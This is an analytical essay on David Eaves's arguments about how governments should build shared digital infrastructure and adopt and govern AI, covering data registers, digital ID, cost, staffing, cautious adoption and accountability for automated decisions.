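# David Eaves on how governments should adopt and govern artificial intelligence

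## Eaves's picture of the digital state

David Eaves, a Canadian scholar of digital government, is an associate professor at University College London (UCL) and co-deputy director of its Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. He writes about how governments should use software, data and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. His advice on AI rests on an older and more general argument that a government that wants good digital services must first reorganize the systems underneath them, so that agencies share records and tools instead of each building its own. Most of that argument is about ordinary databases and websites, and AI enters it late.

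His career explains some of the emphasis. In the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by David Eaves* (2026), a filmed interview, he traces his interest to a friend's job at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. Its contributors were quarrelling, and Eaves, who had a background in negotiation, began to help. He noticed that open-source programmers and civil servants both produce public goods, but in almost opposite ways. He says Firefox also existed to stop Microsoft from cornering the browser market and then owning the standards of the web, and he is still concerned with who owns standards.

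He moved from open code to open data, meaning government data that anyone may reuse. *About David* dates his work on Vancouver's open-data motion to 2009. He also built an unofficial portal for Canadian federal data, so that when officials said they could not publish data, he could point to ministries that already did. His later software company, ReCollect, grew out of an email reminder for Vancouver's confusing garbage schedule and ended up serving over 400 governments, according to *David Eaves*, a short EUI biography. Eaves says the idea was worth a blog post and the value lay in carrying it out. ReCollect gave hundreds of cities a tool that none had to build alone, which is close to what he now recommends to ministries, though that parallel is an inference. He taught at the Harvard Kennedy School from 2016 to 2022 before moving to UCL.

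### Three layers

Governments began using computers in the 1950s, first for the census and then for payroll and other back-office work. They built large systems that each handled every part of a single job. When the web arrived, they used it mainly to publish information. Eaves estimates that people didn't really start to transact with the state online until about 2005, and by then governments were used to building separate systems. At Chatham House, the London policy institute, where he chaired a panel, Eaves described the result as the old paper bureaucracy rebuilt in hardened silos. Each service collects its own data, runs its own sign-in and hires its own vendor to take card payments. When his Canadian interviewer remarked that such silos are called departments, Eaves answered that the truth is much worse, because usually every service has its own system, and two systems inside one department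 may not exchange any data.

His alternative starts from the records. For many facts, a state needs one authoritative record that every service draws on, which he calls a source of truth. Eaves regards settling such facts as the core function of government, including who is a citizen, where the border runs, what the law says and who owns a given plot of land. Commerce also depends on these records, since a bank can lend against a house only if it can find out who owns it. In a 2026 blog post, *Data Localization is the Answer. What Was the Question?*, Eaves adds that the state owes special care to the records it holds because citizens cannot opt out of supplying them. As AI enables anyone to fabricate convincing images and video, he expects governments to have to "double down" on their ability to assert what is true.

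Shared components sit above the records. They are functions that a government builds once and many services reuse. Eaves's examples are sign-in, payments, reminders, appointment scheduling and electronic signatures, none of which is specific to a single service such as fishing licences or pensions.

The top layer holds what is specific to one programme, such as the eligibility rules for a particular benefit. A team opening a new service reuses the records and components from below and writes only the top layer. Eaves credits this arrangement with making leading governments much quicker to adapt to shocks like COVID, though he offers this as an observation, without measurements. Coyle, Eaves and Vasconcellos (2026), in *Digital Infrastructure*, liken siloed systems to a dozen roads built between the same two places.

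Eaves mentions in passing the example of someone who moves house. Under the siloed design, the tax office, the licensing agency, the health service and the child-benefit office each keep their own copy of her address, so she has to update it on four websites, each with its own password. If she forgets the licensing agency, its next letter goes to her old flat, and the state holds two addresses for her with no rule for deciding which is right.

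Under the layered design, she signs in once, with an identity that every agency accepts, and changes her address in the one authoritative register. The other agencies either receive the change through a data exchange (a system for sending records securely under common rules) or look the address up when they need it. The next form she opens already has the new address filled in. Eaves's brief account omits that errors spread the same way. If a clerk enters the wrong house number, all four agencies have it wrong, so people need an easy way to see their record and get it fixed.

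None of this requires one giant database. In Peru, which has run a national data exchange since 2011, each agency keeps ownership of the data it supplies. Fetter, Rao and Eaves (2025), in *2025 State of Digital Public Infrastructure Report*, report that the exchange cut the time to register a company from 40 days to 72 hours, and later to 24 hours. A 2016 decree helped by forbidding public bodies to ask people for documents already available through the exchange. Without that ban, agencies could have kept asking out of habit. The account comes largely from the Peruvian government, so it is better evidence of how the design works than of how much it saved.

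### Digital public infrastructure

Eaves now argues much of this case in terms of digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared digital systems that many public and private services build on, under rules that serve the public interest. DPI extends beyond the layered model, which describes the inside of government, because banks and shops use it too.

Digital public infrastructure usually has three parts, and Eaves ties each to something states have done for centuries. States have long vouched for who people are, for instance with birth certificates. The digital counterpart is an identity system such as India's Aadhaar, which lets people prove who they are with biometrics. Eaves and Sandman put it at over 1.3 billion users in *What is Digital Public Infrastructure?* States also issued coins so that people did not have to barter. Brazil's digital counterpart is Pix, an instant payment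 system led by the central bank, which reached 76 per cent of adults within two years of its launch. Finally, states fixed weights, measures and official languages so that people could exchange information. In Estonia, X-Road now does part of this job by linking the country's separate databases in a data exchange.

Identity and payments belong to the middle of the layered model, while data exchange moves records between the layers. The registers at the bottom are missing from the three-part list, which is odd given how much Eaves emphasizes them. The OECD's *Digital public infrastructure* lists six components, adding digital post, notifications and base registries (the OECD's term for the authoritative records) to the usual three, and in that respect it fits his model of government better.

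Eaves applies two tests to distinguish infrastructure from software that is merely important. One is common standards. A standard has to be good enough that people give up a slightly better private arrangement because the shared one is cheaper, as they do with mains voltage or the size of shipping containers. In his view, a road built extra wide for a mine's trucks fails this test because ordinary traffic has no use for it.

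The other test concerns economic rent, meaning what an owner can charge because users have no alternative. Whoever owns the only power line into a town could charge almost anything. So governments strike a bargain with the private electricity company. The company gets a more or less guaranteed profit, and in return it connects remote communities and does not cut off a household as soon as a bill goes unpaid. Governments hold the price down because most of the value comes from what people do with the electricity.

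Public ownership is therefore optional. Rao and Eaves (2024), in *What is Digital Public Infrastructure and why does it matter?*, report that private operators, overseen by a central bank or financial regulator, ran all the payment systems they found in low-income countries and almost half of those in middle-income countries. Eaves, Mazzucato and Vasconcellos, in *Digital public infrastructure and public value*, argue that the state should go beyond regulation and take a more active part in creating such systems for the common good.

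Many people use the term "digital public infrastructure" (DPI) differently, and Eaves himself says that there are competing definitions. The G20 countries agreed on one in 2023, but Samdub and Rajendra-Nicolucci (2024), in *What is Digital Public Infrastructure?*, call it too broad to be useful. They distinguish two visions within it. The first compares DPI to roads and wants the state to promote identity, payment and data systems, on the Indian pattern, to make the economy more efficient. The second takes public radio as its model and wants online spaces for public debate that do not depend on the big technology companies. Most of the money has gone to the first. Samdub (2025), in *"Digital Public Infrastructure" at a Turning Point*, reserves the abbreviation "DPI" for the Indian-influenced model and spells the phrase out for everything else.

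Eaves plainly sides with roads, though he puts more stress than most on who writes the rules. Awkwardly for him, his standard example of digital identity, Aadhaar, is also the one critics usually cite to show what goes wrong. Samdub and Rajendra-Nicolucci say that India built its systems from the top down with little input from civil society, and that the poorest lost out. The AI Now Institute's *Toward Public Digital Infrastructure* (2024) also cites Aadhaar in warning that a vague term can hide conflicts between the aims of those who build under it. Under Eaves's own second test, Aadhaar's size doesn't count in its favor until someone has examined how India governs it.

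### What the DPI Map counts

Eaves set up the DPI Map at UCL to find out how common these systems are. Across 210 countries, Fetter and colleagues found 64 with a "DPI-like" digital identity system, 97 with a payment system and 103 with a data exchange, as of September 2025. *The Digital Public Infrastructure Map* (UCL Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose, 2025) lists as current a dataset dated 27 October 2025, which corrects formatting and record counts.

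The totals depend heavily on the researchers' criteria. For identity, they began with the 100 countries that claim a working digital ID, kept the 90 whose systems can authenticate someone, and then kept the 64 where at least two sectors use it. Dropping the last condition would raise the total by 26. The DPI Map counts a payment system only if it works in real time and the central bank at least partly operates it. Rao and Eaves's definition is less strict because it also allows a regulated private operator. A data exchange has to be active and designed to work across sectors.

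| Income group | Countries | Digital ID | Payments | Data exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Lower-middle | 51 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Upper-middle | 54 | 16 | 25 | 28 |
| High | 71 | 35 | 55 | 51 |

Eaves often says that the most interesting work is happening in emerging markets. He may be right, but more than half of the identity and payment systems in the count are in high-income countries. Lower-middle-income countries stand out for systems that are still planned or in pilot.

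Using a stricter standard than the DPI Map, the World Bank's *Global Digital Public Infrastructure Program* (2026) finds fast, inclusive payment systems in only 8 per cent of lower-middle-income countries and 16 per cent of upper-middle-income ones. The Map's figures work out at about 29 and 46 per cent. The World Bank also counts people, and reports that 2.9 billion of them lack a digital ID they can use for online transactions. A country can have a system on the Map while many of its residents have no access to it.

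A more basic gap is that Eaves describes the Map as tracking systems governed in the public interest, yet none of the conditions for counting an identity system concerns governance. The dataset records governance separately, and the results are patchy. Only 55 per cent of the DPI-like identity systems have both of the oversight features that the researchers looked for, and just 3 per cent of payment systems have all three privacy features. These entries record only whether a law or procedure exists. Fetter and colleagues say they cannot tell whether anyone enforces the rules, whether the systems perform well, or whom they leave out. The figure of 64 is therefore a fair count of the countries that have built something of this kind, but it does not show whether building it was a good idea. Deshmukh and Diepeveen (2025), in *Digital Public Infrastructure*, still call the achievements of DPI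 uncertain.

### The dispute over digital ID

Identity draws by far the most opposition of the three parts. People fear that a state able to recognise them everywhere will use that ability to watch them, and that anyone who cannot get or use the ID will be unable to take part in ordinary life.

In a recent case, the UK government announced a mandatory digital ID and presented it largely as a way to catch illegal migrants. David Lawrence of the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, told the Chatham House panel that this confirmed the public's worst fear, that the state would use the ID to catch people out, and that the government then backtracked. Lawrence would have started with something small and voluntary that made daily errands easier. Others worried about exclusion. According to Computer Weekly's *Digital ID must not deepen exclusion*, the proposals could have made a smartphone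 ID the default proof of identity for everything from work to childcare by 2029, which would have been hard on anyone without a suitable phone.

Eaves says that people with these worries deserve a hearing, but he argues that some form of digital ID is coming regardless. Banks already distrust phone calls because AI can copy a customer's voice, and they will want stronger proof of who is calling. Many people already sign in to services through Apple or Google, and even if an Apple ID were one day tied to a birth certificate, Apple would still be the gatekeeper. For Eaves, the open question is whether a company, the government, or some mixture of the two governs the ID.

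This argument works well against anyone who thinks that refusing a public ID means having no ID at all. It is much less persuasive to someone who fears the state itself, because it puts the government in charge. Eaves and Sandman had a better answer in their earlier essay, where they wrote that government participation alone does not amount to public oversight and that civil society and the groups affected should help design the system. Even if some form of digital ID is inevitable, it need not be compulsory or link all of a person's records. Peru, for example, has kept its physical card for people with poor connectivity while it pilots an ID on the phone.

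An audience member at Chatham House asked whether established democracies lag on digital ID because their citizens have good reason to be wary, given what governments elsewhere do with such technology. Eaves said he had nearly the opposite worry. Many of the early adopters, including India, Brazil and Estonia, were democracies. He expects other kinds of government to want the model as it proves successful and gets cheaper, and China to be happy to supply them. He did not yet know what norms should apply when that happens.

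## Why AI depends on earlier investment in data and systems

Eaves extends his case for authoritative records and shared components to AI, arguing that a government will get little from the technology unless it has already put its records and systems in order. He reasons that AI services need reliable records and access to them across agencies, and that shared systems make both affordable.

Suppose a parent asks a government's AI assistant about help with childcare costs. The assistant can explain the rules using only the published guidance, but to tell her whether she qualifies, it needs her income from the tax office and her children's ages from the birth register. If the tax office has the wrong income, the answer will be wrong however good the model is. If the assistant can't reach the birth register, it has to ask her to upload a certificate, as the old web form did. Building these connections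 costs money. Connecting ten agencies directly to one another takes 45 links, while connecting them through a common exchange takes ten.

The premises are a reconstruction of Eaves's argument. He comes closest to stating the third in an article with Diane Coyle and Beatriz Vasconcellos, where they predict that AI will make fragmented systems more expensive to maintain and propose shared infrastructure as the remedy. They also state the second, but for digital services in general, which they say depend on connecting different datasets. On the first, Eaves argues at length that states need authoritative records, but his reasons concern government and commerce as a whole. Applying them to an AI service that looks up a citizen's file takes a small inference.

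### Putting AI into public services

Eaves is also a co-author of a longer paper on the subject, *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Digital Public Infrastructure* (Nagar and Eaves, 2024), which is about how AI and DPI can help each other. Sarosh Nagar, also at UCL, conceived the paper and wrote the draft, and Eaves helped revise it, so it is better to read it as a position Eaves endorsed than as his own wording.

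The paper's first half describes how AI can make public systems easier to use. India is building Bhashini, a translation system meant to let people use identity, payment and other services in their own language. For languages with little data, contributors around the country transcribe material and check each other's translations. Machine learning helps Singapore stop fraud by authenticating people who sign in to Singpass, its national digital identity. In Denmark, a chatbot called Muni helps people in 37 municipalities find and use public services. Nagar and Eaves also suggest recommender systems that would point citizens to services they might need, though they concede that examples are rare.

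They call these uses "empirically validated", which is too strong. The paper shows that governments have built or launched the tools, but it has no figures on how accurate they are, how much fraud they prevent or how many more people they reach. Larson, Pande and Chatterjee (2026), three consultants at Boston Consulting Group, report in *Why AI needs digital public infrastructure to deliver for citizens* that by 2026 Bhashini did connect to Aadhaar and to India's main payment system. They add that AI and DPI are not yet combined at scale, partly because agencies keep their data and procedures apart and AI can't reliably draw on them. This is the same point as the second premise, made by people outside Eaves's circle.

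Nagar and Eaves's first worry about such tools is inference cost, the cost of running a trained model each time someone uses it. A national system may have hundreds of millions of users. Nagar and Eaves also expected models like OpenAI's o1, released shortly before they wrote, to raise the cost of every query, because these models compute for longer to give better answers.

Suppose 50 million people each make ten requests a month, and each request uses 2,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write and that suppliers charge for. That is a trillion tokens a month. If a small model costs 20 cents per million tokens and a top model costs $15, the monthly bill is $200,000 with the small model and $15 million with the top one. These prices are simplified, since suppliers usually charge more for tokens written than for tokens read. If the top model also writes 10,000 tokens of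 reasoning before each answer, usage rises sixfold and the bill passes $1 billion a year.

Nagar and Eaves advise governments to use smaller models wherever they are good enough. In the example, sending nine requests in ten to the small model cuts the $15 million bill to about $1.7 million. Even the full $15 million is 30 cents per person per month, so for a rich country this looks like a reason to choose models carefully rather than to hold back from using AI. The cost is a more serious obstacle for a poor country, or for a service that must process a long case file with every request.

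### Old systems

Their second worry is legacy software, old systems that a government still runs but can no longer easily update. AI tools may not work with it, and Nagar and Eaves say governments may have to redesign large parts of the code beneath their shared systems, which is slow and expensive.

In Britain, officials estimated that 28 per cent of central government systems were legacy systems in 2024, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinize public spending. The government had promised repair plans for the 72 riskiest, but 21 of them still had no funding. In *Whitehall and AI*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Aiyar-Majeed and Gill mention a pensions system from 1988 that manages records of around £104 billion in payments, and a police database from 1974.

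Legacy systems cost money whether or not a government adds AI to them. In *Government services*, a UK Parliament report on what public services cost, MPs found that departments need extra people and procedures to work around the limits of old IT. Those systems also make it harder for departments to collect data on their own costs, so they may not know how much they would save by replacing them.

### Training models on public data

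In the second half of their paper, Nagar and Eaves reverse the relationship and propose DPI as a source of training data for AI. They cite a forecast that developers could use up the supply of human-written text by 2028. Identity and payment systems collect large amounts of data in standard formats and, they say, only with people's consent, so governments could release this data to developers. They expect it to be more representative than text from the internet because, in theory, everyone uses these systems, including Indigenous communities whose traditional knowledge rarely gets into training sets. They give the example of artemisinin, a malaria drug derived from traditional Chinese medicine.

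This is the weakest part of the paper. Language models learn mainly from sentences, and even a billion identity or payment records contain almost none. An identity record typically holds a name, a date of birth, an address and perhaps fingerprints, and a payment record holds two accounts, an amount and a time. Payment records could usefully train a model to spot fraud, but the paper is about frontier models. Enrolling people for an ID doesn't record their medicinal recipes either. Medical notes and social workers' case files do contain a lot of language, but people have especially good reasons to keep those private.

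The claim about consent is also doubtful. Someone who enrols for a digital ID to collect a pension has agreed, at most, to what the pension requires. Nagar and Eaves say governments must obtain informed consent before collecting data for public training sets, but they describe the benefits as if people had already given it. Calling such records consent-based is hard to reconcile with Eaves's point that citizens cannot opt out of supplying them.

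Nagar and Eaves are more careful about whether the data represents all citizens. They accept that marginalized people may be unable to use a government platform or may distrust it, in which case training a model on the platform's data could make the model more biased. They recommend that governments first audit the data to check that it comes from a representative sample of citizens.

As evidence that the approach is already working, they write that India's government has put the "massive volume" of data from Aadhaar into public datasets for start-ups, citing a government press release and an article in *Time*. Larson and colleagues, however, describe AIKosh, an Indian initiative that gathers local datasets for training AI models. Ilavarasan (2025), in *Bridging AI and DPI for Long-term Development*, written for the UN Development Programme, gives language databases and local crop and weather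 data as examples of what developers can use. Neither describes the release of more than a billion people's identity records, and India's Aadhaar Act of 2016 forbids anyone to share the fingerprints and iris scans.

Collecting language data on purpose, as Bhashini does, seems more promising. Larson and colleagues report that the African Next Voices project has recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages across Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. DPI can supply common formats and sharing rules so that developers can combine recordings from different institutions.

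The readiness claim holds even if this proposal fails, because the childcare assistant still has to look up the parent's income when she asks. That record must be correct whether or not anyone trains a model on it.

### Paying for shared systems

AI takes up only a few lines of the March 2026 article. Coyle and colleagues expect fragmentation to add costs "from data storage to computing power", but they give no estimate. This is plausible because agencies that keep separate copies of the same records would each have to pay to store them, clean them and run models on them.

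Much of the article is about existing systems that do too little. Only about half of national ID systems support more than two public services. South Africa has eight national data exchanges, each operating in isolation, so an AI service on one may be unable to fetch a record from an agency on another.

The authors held workshops with finance officials from over 50 countries to find out why governments keep building this way. One official complained that budgets have no category for "systems that benefit everyone but belong to no one". A ministry that funds a shared register bears the whole cost, but other ministries get most of the benefit. The usual cost-benefit analysis assesses projects one at a time and tends to miss those gains. Donors add to the problem when they launch projects without planning who will pay for them later.

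Eaves and his co-authors propose giving finance ministries a larger role. Digital ministries usually lack the power to make other departments use a shared system, whereas finance ministries control the money. Uganda requires agencies to submit their IT needs collectively, so that its finance ministry can spot overlapping requests and steer agencies towards existing systems. Cambodia's finance ministry went further and took on the national data exchange itself, starting with business registration. Most finance ministries are more passive. "We're goalkeepers, not strikers," one official said, meaning that they judge other people's proposals and seldom shape them.

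The article builds on *The economics of shared digital infrastructures* (2025), a UCL policy report that Eaves wrote with Coyle, Vasconcellos and Sumedha Deshmukh. The report proposes a way to value shared systems that covers direct savings, effects that build up over time and changes in whole markets. In slides for finance officials, Eaves (2025) explains that the team interviewed policymakers and analysed over 60 reports and papers on the impact of DPI. A finance ministry can use the resulting framework to see which benefits to look for, but not to estimate how much it would gain. That is a practical weakness, because the officials at the workshops insisted that value for money must be visible quickly.

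Coyle and colleagues illustrate the harm done by fragmentation with America's Paycheck Protection Program, an $800 billion scheme that lent money to businesses during the pandemic so that they could keep paying their staff. Citing research by the economist David Autor and others, they say that at best between a quarter and a third of the money reached the workers most in need, while the rest went to wealthier households. Autor's group concluded that other rich countries had used modern administrative systems to direct aid to firms in distress. The example is a good argument for having reliable records before a crisis, but it has little to do with AI, and better records would have helped only if the programme's rules had also required officials to target the money.

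### Could AI come first?

The readiness claim holds only if a government must fix its data and systems before AI becomes useful, and that may no longer be true. Older software generally needed data in the right format. A current model can read a scanned form, identify two differently written addresses as probably the same flat, and flag cases where they conflict. Other products connect scattered databases without replacing them. The Center for Global Development's *Why AI Is Eating the Policy World* mentions the American company Palantir, whose software makes it easier to build AI applications on messy public databases. Models that write code could also help governments rewrite their old systems, the costly job Nagar and Eaves had in mind in 2024. On this view, a government that waits for perfect registers delays using its best tool for fixing them.

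There is also evidence that AI can help where the state's records are poor. The Center for Global Development cites studies in which AI tutoring raised English scores in Nigeria's Edo State by 0.23 standard deviations after 13 hours, and maths scores in Ghana by 0.37 after 30 hours. In Kenya, clinicians who used a language model as a safety check gave 14 per cent fewer recommendations that posed critical risks to patients. The Center calls these examples selective and notes that some of the pupils simply had extra lessons. Still, tutoring in maths, translating a leaflet and summarizing a report do not require a national identity system or a data exchange, so the first premise holds only for services that decide or act on individual cases.

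For those services the objection is much weaker. The following reply draws on Eaves's idea of a source of truth but is not his own. A model can detect that the state has two addresses for someone and estimate which is newer. But if a fine or a court summons depends on the answer, somebody needs the authority to decide which address counts, and a more accurate estimate does not provide that authority. Access is a legal and political matter too. Officials told the Public Accounts Committee that sharing data across government requires a change of culture, and even a more capable model cannot read a file that an agency refuses to share. Data-integration products can also create a procurement problem by becoming another system that is hard to leave.

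Recent British evidence mostly supports the readiness claim, though less firmly than it first appears. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Sarah Munby, then the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, called the wider work on digital and data "an essential enabler" of AI in the public sector. The committee agreed that old technology and poor data were putting adoption at risk, and found little sign of AI working at scale. In a survey of 87 government bodies for the National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*, 70 per cent were piloting or planning AI, but the committee notes that only 37 per cent had deployed any. Access to good data was a barrier for 62 per cent, but a shortage of staff with AI skills was a barrier for more, 70 per cent. The survey also dates from before March 2024,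 when models were far less able to handle messy data.

The 2026 findings are more useful on that point because better models were available by then. In March the committee returned to fraud and error, which cost the UK government an estimated £55 billion to £81 billion a year. It called the public sector's use of data analytics "underdeveloped", according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026). Catching a false claim often means comparing records from different agencies, so the readiness claim should apply here. The committee did blame fragmented data, but it also blamed inadequate digital leadership, according to Public Finance's *PAC urges beefed up data analytics capability to tackle fraud and error* (2026), so the case cannot show how much improving the data alone would achieve.

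The Government Digital Service and the National Archives tested this more directly when they explored how to prepare legislation and case law for use by AI. Horton (2026), in *GDS and National Archives pilot highlights importance of data maturity for AI*, reports that the Government Digital Service now urges public bodies to work on data quality, governance and skills before they invest in AI. Even legal texts needed preparation, though they are much tidier than most government records. But the project had completed only its discovery phase, and nobody has compared its approach with starting with AI and cleaning up the data along the way.

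The third premise, that shared systems make good data affordable, has the least support from British experience. In 2018 the government launched a strategy for departments to share back-office IT. Eight years later it still had no clear owner or secure funding, and some departments had not fully committed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government departments not sold on shared services strategy, NAO report finds*. Coyle and colleagues could fairly reply that this is what happens when budgets have no place for shared systems. A department head might instead conclude that an AI product available this year is a safer choice than a shared system that may never arrive.

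Aiyar-Majeed and Gill asked in 2024 whether AI would push governments to fix their data or serve as a "sticking plaster" that lets them put it off. MPs have since warned, in their report on the cost of services, that quick wins often hide poor data. Governments could guard against this by making every AI project fund corrections to the records it uses, although Eaves does not propose this. That money would need protection. Officials told the Public Accounts Committee that funds meant for replacing old systems had too often gone elsewhere.

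## Skilled staff, cautious adoption and accountability

Good records and shared systems are of little use without people who can run them, and Eaves thinks governments undervalue that work. In his interview with the Canada School of Public Service, he calls them "policy obsessed as opposed to being operations obsessed". He says officials want to be the person who whispers in the minister's ear, and value having the right idea above making it happen. He partly blames this attitude for Canada's fall in the UN's ranking of digital government, from third in 2010 to 47th in 2024. He suspects Canada fell more because other countries improved than because it got worse. Its score barely changed, from 0.8448 to 0.8452, which is consistent with his view, though scores from different years are not strictly comparable.

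Eaves cares about routine services because he thinks people judge the whole state by them. If it takes six to twelve months to get a passport, he asks, why would anyone trust the same government to manage a pipeline? He offers this "broken windows theory of government" as an observation and gives no data for it.

### Teaching generalists about technology

Part of Eaves's remedy is to teach every public manager a little about technology. In 2019 he and Tom Steinberg started Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age, which gives universities and government academies free teaching materials. In *Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age*, Eaves, Mergel and colleagues (2026) describe interviewing more than 40 academics and practitioners about the least a manager needs to know. They settled on eight competencies, including designing services around their users, anticipating privacy and security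 risks, improving a service in small steps, and leading teams that combine policy and operations staff, whom they call the two main "castes" in government.

Graduates don't have to become programmers. The authors borrow a standard from Jack Donahue, who oversaw the required courses at the Harvard Kennedy School and wanted students to be able to "detect bullshit" in a field and know which experts to call. They also avoid building the course around particular technologies, because they worry that managers would then look for somewhere to use the newest one. In one example, a manager must choose between AI, whose risks nobody has yet worked out, and a decades-old proprietary system that everyone considers safe but that may become expensive and hard to maintain. The manager needs to know enough to question the specialists about both.

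By October 2024, 65 professors at 51 universities had made the course's competencies a permanent part of their teaching, and the organization now counts over 100 universities and 40,000 learners. It has also begun to train teachers on AI. But Eaves and colleagues concede that they have no evidence that the course has changed how governments operate. Their first interviewees came from their own network and already believed that public managers lacked these skills, so the interviews are weak evidence of how serious the shortage is.

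### What happened to 18F

Training generalists takes years, but a government can also hire technologists directly. *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) examines 18F, a team the US government set up in 2014, after the disastrous launch of Healthcare.gov, and closed in March 2025. Hillary Hartley co-founded 18F, so the article is partly an insider's defence.

18F started as a consultancy for other agencies. When its staff kept meeting the same problem, they published advice on it, then built a tool, and handed some of the best tools to their parent department to run for the whole government. Complying with security, privacy and accessibility rules could push the cost of even a one-page federal website to between $3 million and $5 million. 18F built Federalist, a platform that already met those rules, which cut the cost of a new site to almost nothing. Login.gov, a shared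 sign-in, developed the same way, though Eaves and Hartley call its success uneven. Eaves recommends shared components like these, and at 18F they grew out of small projects without central planning.

18F was funded by a long-term loan, which it had to repay by charging agencies for its advice. This gave it time to develop tools and a strong reason to be useful, because no agency had to hire it. But staff had to keep selling their services, sometimes instead of doing more critical work. Some agencies preferred familiar vendors even after poor results, and traditional contractors lobbied against 18F. Eaves and Hartley say that CALC, 18F's tool for comparing contract prices, has saved hundreds of millions of dollars, but they don't show how they know. If so, most of that money presumably stayed with the agencies that paid lower prices, which would not have helped 18F repay its loan.

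Eaves and Hartley conclude that such teams need core funding, champions at the top of government and digital experts spread across agencies. Core funding would have reduced the selling, but an administration that wants to close a team can cut its budget too. Experts spread across every agency are harder to remove all at once. Eaves's comments on DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, help explain why such cuts win support. He says people who have given up on effective government see only a choice between bad, expensive government and bad, cheap government, so they choose the cheap one. In Britain, the Fabian Society's *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (2026) also warns that AI reform needs investment in people and that cutting headcount would be a false economy.

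### The fast-follower rule

Even a well-staffed government has to decide when a technology is ready. Eaves wants government to be a "fast follower", letting private firms try the technology first and pay for the mistakes. Government should then adapt what works within a few years of its becoming established good practice in business, which may be long after the technology appears. He says government can currently take decades to do this. He applies the same rule to AI, saying he doesn't want governments to burn "tens or hundreds of millions of dollars" finding out where it is useful.

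Eaves's main reason for caution is trust. If a firm betrays the public and goes bust, others replace it, but for a government such a breach is "existential". Taken literally, that is too strong, since states survive terrible scandals. His point that citizens cannot opt out of public records is a better argument. A writer for Nesta, the British innovation foundation, makes the same point about any service that only the state provides. A government can harm people for years without losing them as customers, so it needs to take more care before it adopts AI.

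Eaves expects AI's long-term impact to be "very real and very significant" but finds the short-term impact "much less clear", especially for government. He calls himself a sceptic about blockchain, but not about AI.

The rule works less well when the technology keeps changing. If a practice takes two years to settle and government takes three more to adapt it, a government finishing in late 2026 would be adopting what firms first tried in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Eaves could reply that some practices stay useful when models change, such as testing on real cases, keeping logs and being able to switch a system off. That would be a sensible version of the rule, but he hasn't stated it explicitly.

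Waiting to adopt AI does not keep it out of the office, either. In Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, David Black says that many British civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones. David Tyrell of SailPoint, a security company, told a conference covered by Think Digital Partners (2026) that the best remedy is to give people the tools they need. The advice is sound, even though SailPoint has a commercial interest, because an employer can at least monitor the tools it supplies.

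In *AI in government*, written for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Lewis (2026) recommends starting now with small pilots in lower-risk work, such as cleaning data, summarizing documents and drafting plans. Lewis's position on core services is close to Eaves's, that governments should not take on more risk than business does. Lewis also warns that AI may speed up the wrong step. The US personnel office could use it to read scanned retirement files, but if staff still have to fetch paper records from underground storage in Boyers, Pennsylvania, pensioners will wait almost as long.

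Britain has tried something like this on a larger scale. According to GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), AI tools have summarized over 150,000 probation meetings. GDS does not say how much time this saved or how often the summaries were wrong. If each summary saved ten minutes, the total would be 25,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 15 people, which is useful but not transformative. Departments ran good pilots but struggled to expand them. They found it hard to show value early on, ran into procurement and data problems, and repeated each other's work. GDS is now moving to fewer, larger projects.

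These results support Eaves's doubts about the short term. They give less support to waiting, because departments learned about the obstacles by trying, and a few more years of business experience would not have fixed their data.

Low-risk work is also harder to recognize than Lewis's list suggests. Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart, two Canadian academics writing in the magazine Policy Options, describe a case in which Canada's immigration department refused a woman's application for permanent residence because her job duties did not match the experience she claimed. A generative AI tool had got the duties wrong. The department says its tools never recommend a refusal and only summarize and produce documents, which it rates as low risk. But an officer who trusts a false summary can reach the wrong decision, and a probation summary could mislead in the same way.

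Business is a poor guide to such decisions. Banks and insurers also use software to help decide whom to turn down, but their customers can try a competitor, while someone whom Canada refuses has no other government to ask for the same thing.

### Checks on automated decisions

Eaves made a similar point six years before the interview, when he and Naeha Rashid argued in *Facial recognition technology requires checks and balances* (Policy Options, 2020) that governments should set a higher bar for privacy than the private sector rather than model their policies on it. That seems to conflict with letting business go first. The two positions are compatible if government copies firms' engineering and sets its own standards for consent and fairness, though Eaves has not made that distinction himself.

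The article was about Nexus, a programme that speeds pre-approved travellers across the border between Canada and the United States and that was replacing iris scanners with facial recognition. An iris scan requires the traveller to look into a machine, which gives her a chance to refuse, whereas a camera can recognize her face from a distance without her knowledge. Eaves and Rashid concluded that the technology no longer requires the traveller's consent, and that only policy can restore that requirement.

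Eaves and Rashid also objected to how governments test such tools. Nexus members are mostly well off and have little reason to fear the state, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how other people would fare. Some organizations instead experiment on people who cannot easily object, such as prisoners. They preferred to test with a wide range of people who know about the trial and agree to it. Unrepresentative testing is also a problem for the fast-follower rule, because a firm's willing customers may be quite unlike a welfare agency's claimants.

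The article recommends a sound legal basis, public debate about limits, and a body with sufficient oversight. It also mentions police forces that were secretly testing Clearview AI, a facial recognition service. *Weak Privacy, Weak Procurement* (Stevens and Brandusescu, 2021) later reported that over 30 Canadian police departments had used free trials of the service without the public's knowledge.

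All three demands also apply to software that helps decide on benefits or visas. The point about consent partly applies too, since people often can't tell that a program has assessed their file unless the law requires officials to tell them. Canada has a federal Directive on Automated Decision-making. Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, describes its questionnaire of 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation, but classes the directive as non-binding soft law. The Dais' *Facing the Realities of Facial Recognition Technology* lists public notice, bias testing, staff training and a final human decision in high-impact cases among the directive's requirements, and recommends that Canada's Privacy Act match them.

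Having a human make the final decision protects people only if that human can really disagree with the computer. Tusikov and Haggart argue that staff tend to treat a computer's output as authoritative, especially when short of time, and that relying on it erodes the skills they need to catch its errors. They note that Canada plans to deploy AI at scale while cutting 28,000 government jobs by 2029.

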